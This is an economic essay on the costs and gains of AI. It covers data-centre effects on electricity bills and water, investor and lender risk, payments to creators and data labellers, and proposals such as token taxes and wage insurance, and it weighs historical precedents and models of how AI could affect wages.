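Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which expected between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. They can raise other people's bills even when they pay for every unit they use. In the largest American power market, PJM, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, an auction decides what to pay power stations for being available at times of peak demand. Every station gets the same price, so extra demand makes all the existing capacity more expensive too. A simplified example:

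| | Before data centres | With data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 100 units | 110 units |
| Price per unit | $10 | $30 |
| Total cost | $1,000 | $3,300 |
| Paid by data centres | none | $300 |
| Paid by everyone else | $1,000 | $3,000 |

The data centres cause the whole increase of $2,300 and pay $300 of it. The owners of power stations receive the money.

PJM's price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres, not all of which run AI, accounted for $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion cost. That $9.3 billion comes to almost $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

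High prices are supposed to attract new power stations, but these take years to build. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new customer can lower other people's bills, as streetcars did for Samuel Insull's other customers in Chicago. Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that average electricity prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. Much of that growth used existing capacity. Data centres are now large enough to use up the spare capacity, so the same pattern may not hold over the next few years.

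A utility usually pays for new power lines up front and recovers the cost over decades through rates that its state regulator approves. If a data centre uses less power than it requested, or closes after five years, the utility's other customers may have to pay off the lines.

Water is a smaller problem nationally, but it is sometimes a serious one locally. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or about 0.1% of what public water systems supply in a year. But in the small city of The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Generating electricity for the country's data centres used about twelve times as much water as the centres used directly, often far from the centres themselves.

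On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water and air pollution. The votes took place where opponents had got a measure onto the ballot, so the results exaggerate how hostile the country as a whole is to data centres. Such votes can keep a data centre out of a town but do little for the town's electricity bills, since households in the PJM region, for example, pay for the demand of data centres several states away.

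### Investors and lenders

Investors have so far borne more risk than actual losses. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. That is nearly a tenth of annual US GDP, but it includes leases of up to thirty years and some commitments unrelated to AI.

Capital spending in a single year is a fairer comparison. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to $740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure would be about 2.3% of American national output, compared with the 7.3% of British output that went into railways in 1847. Some of the money buys equipment and buildings abroad, so the amount spent within the United States is a smaller share of its output.

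Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. Both are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected life, so much of this spending will reduce profits in later years. Suppose half of the $740 billion buys chips and servers that last six years and half buys buildings that last twenty. Depreciation on this one year's purchases would then be about $80 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $67 billion.

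When companies can't or won't pay from their own cash, they borrow, sometimes through separate companies. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint company to build a data centre in Louisiana, with about $27 billion from lenders. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the company. Meta rents the site and can leave after a few years, but it has guaranteed lenders part of the building's value if it does. Most of the debt stays off Meta's books.

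Large asset managers bought those bonds for clients such as insurers and pension funds. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta's shareholders would lose first, but some of the loss could reach people with pensions who never chose to invest in a data centre, unlike the railway shareholders of the 1840s, who had signed up for their shares.

### Writers, artists and data labellers

AI companies trained their models on books, articles and pictures, mostly without asking or paying. The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over downloading their books from pirate libraries. That is about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books before legal fees, and authors commonly share it with their publishers. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion about every eight days.

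The settlement gives authors no general right to payment. The judge had ruled three months earlier that training a model on books the company had bought was fair use, which needs no permission. That November, the picture agency Getty Images lost most of its case in London against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Other cases continue, and courts may still reach different conclusions.

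Some owners of large collections have sold licences to AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to an AI company, and kept the same amount itself. The licence money goes mainly to big publishers, because no company needs a freelance illustrator's few hundred online pictures badly enough to negotiate for them.

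Creators can also lose customers. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the website Upwork after the release of ChatGPT. Those offering the most affected services, such as proofreading and copywriting, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Experienced and highly rated freelancers fared no better than others, unlike the older employees in the ADP data. This may be because freelancers have to win each new job, while employees keep theirs unless their employer decides to dismiss them.

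Pay for data labellers varies widely. Time reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could train a filter, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Mercor, an American start-up that hires doctors, lawyers and bankers to write and mark exercises for AI models, said in 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average. As models have improved, companies' needs have shifted from simple sorting towards teaching by experts. The better-paid work goes to people who already had good professions, and it is usually contract work that can stop at short notice.

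### Who has gained

People who use chatbots free or cheaply are the largest group of winners. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the benefit by offering Americans money to give up generative AI for a month. The average user wanted $98. Across about 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, or about 0.3% of national output. AI companies charged those users far less than that.

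The estimate is probably the right order of magnitude for that year, when AI was less capable and had fewer users. But people in such experiments find it hard to price something they normally get free. Investors are also temporarily subsidizing part of the benefit, since AI companies have been spending more than they earn. A graduate who can't find a first job may value ChatGPT at $98 a month and still be much worse off.

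Chip makers have gained the most money. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia had sales of about $216 billion and a profit of $120 billion. Employees of AI companies have also made a lot of money. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares. Nvidia and these employees have already received their money, while the companies that bought Nvidia's chips for data centres are still forecasting their returns.

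Firms that adopt AI also appear to be doing well. Revelio Labs reported in its July 2026 edition that their headcount had grown 27% more than that of other firms, with senior jobs growing by 31% and junior ones by 6%. These figures probably overstate AI's effect on growth, because the adopters had been growing faster before they adopted it, and successful firms can more easily afford to experiment. The faster growth in senior jobs is more informative, and it fits the payroll evidence.

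AI may also be helping people start companies. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business applications and registrations rose by 10–20% in industries where AI can do much of the work of founding a firm. This could be an early sign of the reinstatement effect. But many new businesses never employ anyone, and the increase has not appeared in payroll figures.

### Proposals to change the division

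Some regulators have begun to make data centres bear more of the risk they create for other electricity customers. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule for AEP Ohio, a local utility, that requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to twelve years. This protects other customers from paying for unused power lines. It doesn't stop data centres from pushing up the regional auction price, which caused most of the increase in electricity costs in the PJM region. A stricter rule would make data centres supply their own power. The main objection is that many would burn gas to do so, which would spare other customers higher bills but pollute the air for people living nearby. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, have complained about pollution from the gas turbines at a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI.

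Taxing AI itself could raise money for people who lose out. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a percentage charge on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count when they bill for a model's work. At 10%, a $20 bill would produce $2 in tax. The company running the computers would check the number of tokens, apply a standard estimate if it couldn't, and inspect the model directly as a last resort. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would get a share.

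Critics say the tax would discourage innovation. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that risk, and the chance that the United States or China would block the tax. A greater weakness is that they would tax only final consumers, exempting sales to businesses to avoid distorting investment. A company that replaced its clerks with AI agents would therefore not pay the tax, while a student using a chatbot would. Yet the usual argument for such a tax is that employers pay tax on workers but not on machines. The tax would also raise little for now. Even without the exemption, a 10% tax on Anthropic's sales would raise less than $7 billion a year, compared with more than $4 trillion from federal income and payroll taxes.

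Wage insurance would help people who have to take a lower-paid job. The United States has tried it for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. If their new job paid less, the government made up half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker whose pay fell from $48,000 a year to $40,000 would get $4,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and below the age limit, and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total. The scheme would have suited displaced telephone operators, but it would not help graduates who never got a first job, which on present evidence is the most common kind of loss from AI.

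Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, has a proposal that would reach such graduates. Irwin and Brown summarise an essay in which he argues that governments should aim for full employment and not rely on cash payments to people without work. Governments would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sperling adds that when employers compete for staff, workers can demand better pay. But governments would need the revenue first, and the companies spending most on AI currently have little spare cash. Care work also pays much less than the office jobs that graduates expected, so many of them could be worse off even with full employment.

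## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

Wage insurance and full-employment policies assume that people who lose work to AI can find other jobs. When earlier machines took over a trade, the workers or their children usually found other work, though often after years of low pay. AI could break this pattern if it spreads much faster than earlier technologies, or if it can also do the new jobs. But people now have protections that weavers and croppers lacked.

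### How quickly AI is spreading

Esposito and Zhang compare how fast four technologies spread, counting from the first usable product of each. Both work at micro1, which sells data for training AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but most of their adoption figures come from government surveys.

| | Clock starts | What was measured | Share | Years after start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
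| Electricity | 1896, power line from Niagara Falls | Factory power supplied by electric motors | 10% | 8 |
| Personal computers | 1977, first mass-market models | Workers using a computer at work | 25% | 7 |
| | | | 46% | 16 |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commerce | Workers using it at work | 42% | 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 model | Workers using it at work | 45% | 7 |

By this measure, AI has spread among workers about as fast as the internet and more than twice as fast as personal computers. Employers have been slower to adopt it. In October 2026, 24% of American businesses with employees were using AI for any purpose.

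Esposito and Zhang also modeled the economy to estimate how much the speed of change matters. They assumed that the computing behind AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new project takes 25% less effort. Firms in the model hand a task to AI when the computing and checking together cost less than a person. If the whole efficiency gain arrives at once, firms need fewer paid hours before they can find more customers, so total hours fall by 4.6% and real wages by 9%. Hours recover after about three years, as old firms expand and new products appear. If the same gain is spread over about seven years, the expansion nearly offsets the hours saved, and total hours never fall more than 0.23% below their starting level.

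In a workforce of 160 million, the first loss would be more than 7 million jobs and the second about 370,000. Payroll records rule out a sudden loss as large as the first, but not a gradual one as small as the second.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes a single 50% improvement. AI agents became far better at freelance projects in the year to November 2026, and they may improve again before firms have adjusted to the last gain. The model also treats all workers as one household, so it can't show when a small national loss falls mainly on one group, such as recent graduates.

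The case for expecting slow change rests on how organisations work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies. American factory owners waited decades to rebuild their factories around electric motors, and a firm whose employees draft emails with a chatbot has hardly begun to reorganise around AI.

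Kapoor and colleagues contrast their view with technological determinism, the belief that superintelligent AI will easily overcome such obstacles. They attribute this belief to many heads of AI companies, some of whom predict a century of progress in a few years. A more modest argument for fast adoption is that AI agents can use the software and documents a firm already has. A factory owner had good reason to wait until the old steam engine wore out, but a firm can try an agent immediately. It still has to decide who checks the work and who is liable for mistakes, and a better model doesn't settle either question. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore probably right about hospitals and courts, but their view applies less obviously to a new company with no old habits to change.

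### New firms and new jobs in the computer age

Computers are the closest precedent for AI because they also took over office work. They are recent enough to be well documented, and new jobs have had time to appear. Using census data, Esposito and Zhang found that new American firms added about 2.8 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms that had hired their first employee in 1978 or later provided 42% of all payroll jobs.

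These figures don't show that computers created the jobs. Firms open and close in every period, and the figures count a pizzeria that opened in 1985 the same way as a software company. So Esposito and Zhang also compared industries that were more and less exposed to automation. By 1982, existing firms in a more exposed industry had lost extra jobs equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, and new firms had made up less than one percentage point of this. By 1998, new firms seemed to have made up more than half of a larger loss, but this recovery is much less well established than the early losses, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

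Job titles are another measure of new work. Autor and colleagues, whom Esposito and Zhang cite, compared lists of job titles compiled over eight decades and estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had a title that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals, the estimate was 74%.

That is strong evidence that economies keep inventing work, but it covers 78 years, longer than anyone's career. It is less clear how soon new work follows a new technology. In the same data, job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and those added during the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000. This looks like a delayed response to the personal computer. But the economist Jeffrey Lin, using different lists, found that the share of work in new titles fell from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

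The computer age is less reassuring about pay. Acemoglu and Johnson report that the real wages of less educated Americans have fallen significantly since 1980. Robots, automated equipment and office software have reduced the earnings and employment of people who specialised in the tasks they took over. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that economists still disagree about how much automation contributed to the wider stagnation in pay.

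AI has begun to create some work. Esposito and Zhang cite a report that one supplier of training data paid about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each per day. Supplying training data is micro1's own line of business, and Esposito and Zhang consider the work it creates small compared with total employment. The number of American businesses without employees also rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. Most such businesses are part-time, and some owners may have started them because they couldn't find a job.

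### Could labour stop being scarce?

Earlier machines left people with plenty of other work. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts, teach or repair another loom. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI could eventually do this other work too. According to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026), he now leads research at Anthropic, which profits if people believe AI will be that powerful. But he began studying the subject in 2015, long before Anthropic existed.

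Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* begins before the Industrial Revolution, when land was scarce. Population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on, and landowners held the power. Machines then let people produce much more without more land. Owners could keep building machines, but the number of workers grew more slowly, so labour became the scarce input. Korinek credits this scarcity with making living standards in rich countries about twenty times higher than before. If AI and robots can do whatever a worker does, owners can add labour by building another data centre or robot, and competition will push the worker's wage down to the cost of the machine.

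Wages need not fall steadily on the way there. In one of Korinek's simulations, they rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then collapse. A simplified example works similarly. Suppose an economy makes one product, and each unit takes an hour of work on each of ten tasks. The economy has 120 workers, who can do any task, and 480 machines, which are as fast as people but can do only some tasks. Wages and rents are paid in units of the product.

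| Tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Units made per hour | Paid to workers | Paid to machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 480 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 480 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 9 | 480 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 9 | 1,200 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 132 | 12 | 120 |

When machines can do seven tasks, the workers do the other three and can keep only 280 machines busy. Owners of idle machines would rent them out for almost nothing, so the workers receive nearly all the income. When machines can do nine tasks, there are too few machines for all the work, so half the workers do the same jobs as machines. No employer will pay those workers more than it costs to rent a machine. Any worker can do the tenth task, so pay falls there too. Total wages drop from 40 units to 12, although output rises by half.

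If the owners then build more machines, the one task that still needs people limits production again, and wages soar. Wages collapse for good only when machines can do that task too. These swings are far too sharp to be realistic, because real firms can partly work around a shortage, but the example shows why wages depend so much on whether machines end up doing every task or only nearly all of them.

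Economists disagree about which is more likely to matter. Fortune (2026) describes a model by a Yale economist in which AI can do all the work that growth depends on. A person can then earn no more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues instead that even a mild preference for things made or done by people, such as live music, could keep labour's share high. Machines can multiply until one more machine-made good is worth little to anyone, while the number of people stays limited.

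Korinek argues that whether workers could live comfortably on a tiny share of an enormous economy depends on what their wages can buy. He expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, which would make food harder to afford because it takes a lot of energy to produce.

Korinek debated the question with the economists David Autor and Natasha Sarin at a New York Times round table in February 2026, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises. Korinek argued that AI companies would not be making hundred-billion-dollar bets if they expected only minor effects on work. Autor answered that AI companies could succeed without ending work for most people. Silicon Valley has never employed many people, yet American employment grew strongly during its rise. AI could likewise make health care, education and construction more productive, and lead to industries as hard to imagine now as aviation once was.

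The amount invested is poor evidence that investors are right, as those who backed railways in the 1840s found out. Autor's answer also has a gap. New industries employed people in the past because no machine could do the new work, and Korinek points out that this was a regularity of the past two centuries, not an economic law. Railways likewise left horses plenty of short journeys until motor vehicles could make those too.

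For the next few years, Autor's position is easier to defend. Korinek himself estimates that only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive work. The rest involves some physical work, and even if robots could do it, someone would have to build many of them.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out what could happen by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and 0.1 points to the unemployment rate. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

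Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that in the extreme scenario, labour's smaller share is worth almost exactly as much as its share would have been without AI, because national income is about 32% higher. For every $100 the economy would have produced without AI, workers would have received $60 and owners $40. With AI, it produces $132, of which workers receive about $60 and owners $72. A government could tax much of the owners' gain without leaving them worse off than they would have been without AI. But although workers' total income is almost unchanged, those who lose their jobs aren't helped by other workers' raises.

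### Votes, unions and the direction of AI

In 1812 few British workers could vote, unions were illegal and there was no modern welfare state. Transformer points out that AI threatens lawyers, doctors, writers and accountants, who have far more influence over politics and the media than the Luddites had. It still predicts that their resistance will fail, because most people would welcome lower legal fees. That is plausible if they try to ban AI outright, but they may do better if they ask for retraining, compensation or a say in how employers use it, as the Pacific coast dockers did.

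Some modern protections are weaker than they look. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union. Schooling helped earlier generations move from farms into offices, but AI may be hurting recent graduates. The welfare state has a more serious weakness. It depends heavily on taxes on work, so if AI reduced total wages, governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help. Korinek would shift taxes first to consumption and eventually to AI and other capital, whose owners would presumably resist.

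Acemoglu and Johnson regard institutions and technology as parts of the same problem. Ricardo came to doubt that machines always help workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson add that people choose which machines to build and how to use them. They argue that early nineteenth-century science did not require long factory hours or machines that mainly replaced labour. They attribute the rise in wages after about 1850 to different choices about machines, as well as to votes and unions. American manufacturers, for example, standardised parts, which made unskilled workers more productive.

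Acemoglu and Johnson recommend AI tools that give people better information for solving problems and making decisions. They and Autor define "pro-worker" technologies as those that make "human skills and expertise more valuable", according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026). One example could be a system that helps a nurse recognise a rare illness rather than replacing her. They also warn that AI makes it cheaper to monitor employees minute by minute. Employers can use this monitoring to prevent accidents or harassment, but also to make people work harder and weaken their bargaining position over pay.

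It is harder to say who would make these choices with AI, because an employer can use the same model to assist a clerk or to replace one, whereas a power loom could only weave. Inventors therefore have less influence over the outcome than Acemoglu and Johnson's history suggests, and employers, unions and tax law have more. No experiment can show how much the choice of machines mattered in the nineteenth century. On Allen's account, wages caught up mainly because owners had finally built enough factories and houses, which did not require a change in the direction of technology.

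Kapoor and colleagues also want serious reform of the established ways of organising knowledge, work and government, which they see as a source of stability. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If organisations do set the pace of AI's adoption, there may be time for such reforms, but slow adoption doesn't guarantee a prompt response. After the Luddite risings, Parliament took twenty-one years to pass a factory act with inspectors to enforce it.

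### What a handful of cases can show

People usually compare AI with steam or electricity because those technologies succeeded. In the 1950s, promoters promised that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, but hardly anyone selling AI mentions that. Leaving out the disappointments makes large promises look more reliable than they were, and suggests that the people who bore the early costs were always paying for something worthwhile.

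*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and argues that societies eventually absorbed them all. The list includes the Black Death and the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of plants, animals and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. Both killed enormous numbers of people. If societies absorbed these, they can be said to absorb almost anything short of extinction, so their eventual recovery tells us little about how badly a generation can suffer. Makrehchi's test for AI is more useful because it has a time limit. AI fits the old pattern if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, but probably doesn't if it overwhelms them within months.

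Esposito and Zhang's clock also has only three technologies to compare with AI, and they aren't independent, since the internet needed computers and computers needed electricity. Three reassuring cases don't rule out a serious risk from AI. If every major technology had a 30% chance of permanently reducing the demand for human work, there would still be a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that none of the first three did.

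The choice of starting date gives writers a lot of freedom as well. Esposito and Zhang start AI's clock with GPT-2, which few people outside the field ever used. They also give dates for each technology's scientific breakthrough and for the product that made it standard, so the comparison with personal computers can be repeated:

| Clock starts with | Years until about 45% of workers used computers | Years until 45% of workers used AI |
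|---|---|---|
| The breakthrough (microprocessor, 1971; AlexNet image recognition, 2012) | 22 | 13.5 |
| The first usable product (1977; 2019) | 16 | 7 |
| The mass standard (IBM PC, 1981; ChatGPT, 2022) | 12 | 3.5 |

AI spread faster whichever starting dates are used, so that conclusion is fairly safe. But it was 1.6 times as fast with one choice of dates and 3.4 times as fast with another, so a promoter or a critic can pick whichever figure suits the argument. The comparison with electricity depends even more on the starting date. Electric motors took eight years to supply a tenth of factory power if we count from Niagara, but twenty-two if we count from Edison's Pearl Street station in 1882.

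Estimates of historical wage growth also depend on the dates and data chosen. Acemoglu and Johnson note that British real wages were higher in 1821 than in 1819 only because prices had fallen. Even for the same period, 1770 to 1833, estimates of the rise in real wages range from 8% to 40%, depending on whose wages and prices a historian uses.

Schneider and Vipond imagine an economist in 1750 who has excellent data and modern statistical methods but still cannot predict the next century. They use this example to argue for studying the Industrial Revolution instead of recent decades, but it is also a reason not to rely too much on that period. If Korinek is right about labour, an economist today is in the same position, because the records of the past two and a half centuries come from a world in which labour was scarce.

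History can still be useful without providing a forecast. Schneider and Vipond point out that policymakers in the financial crisis of 2007–09 drew on research about the Great Depression, and that President Obama chose two economists for senior posts partly because they had studied it. Knowing about the Depression helped policymakers judge which responses were likely to make the new crisis worse, though they could not predict from one earlier disaster how it would end.
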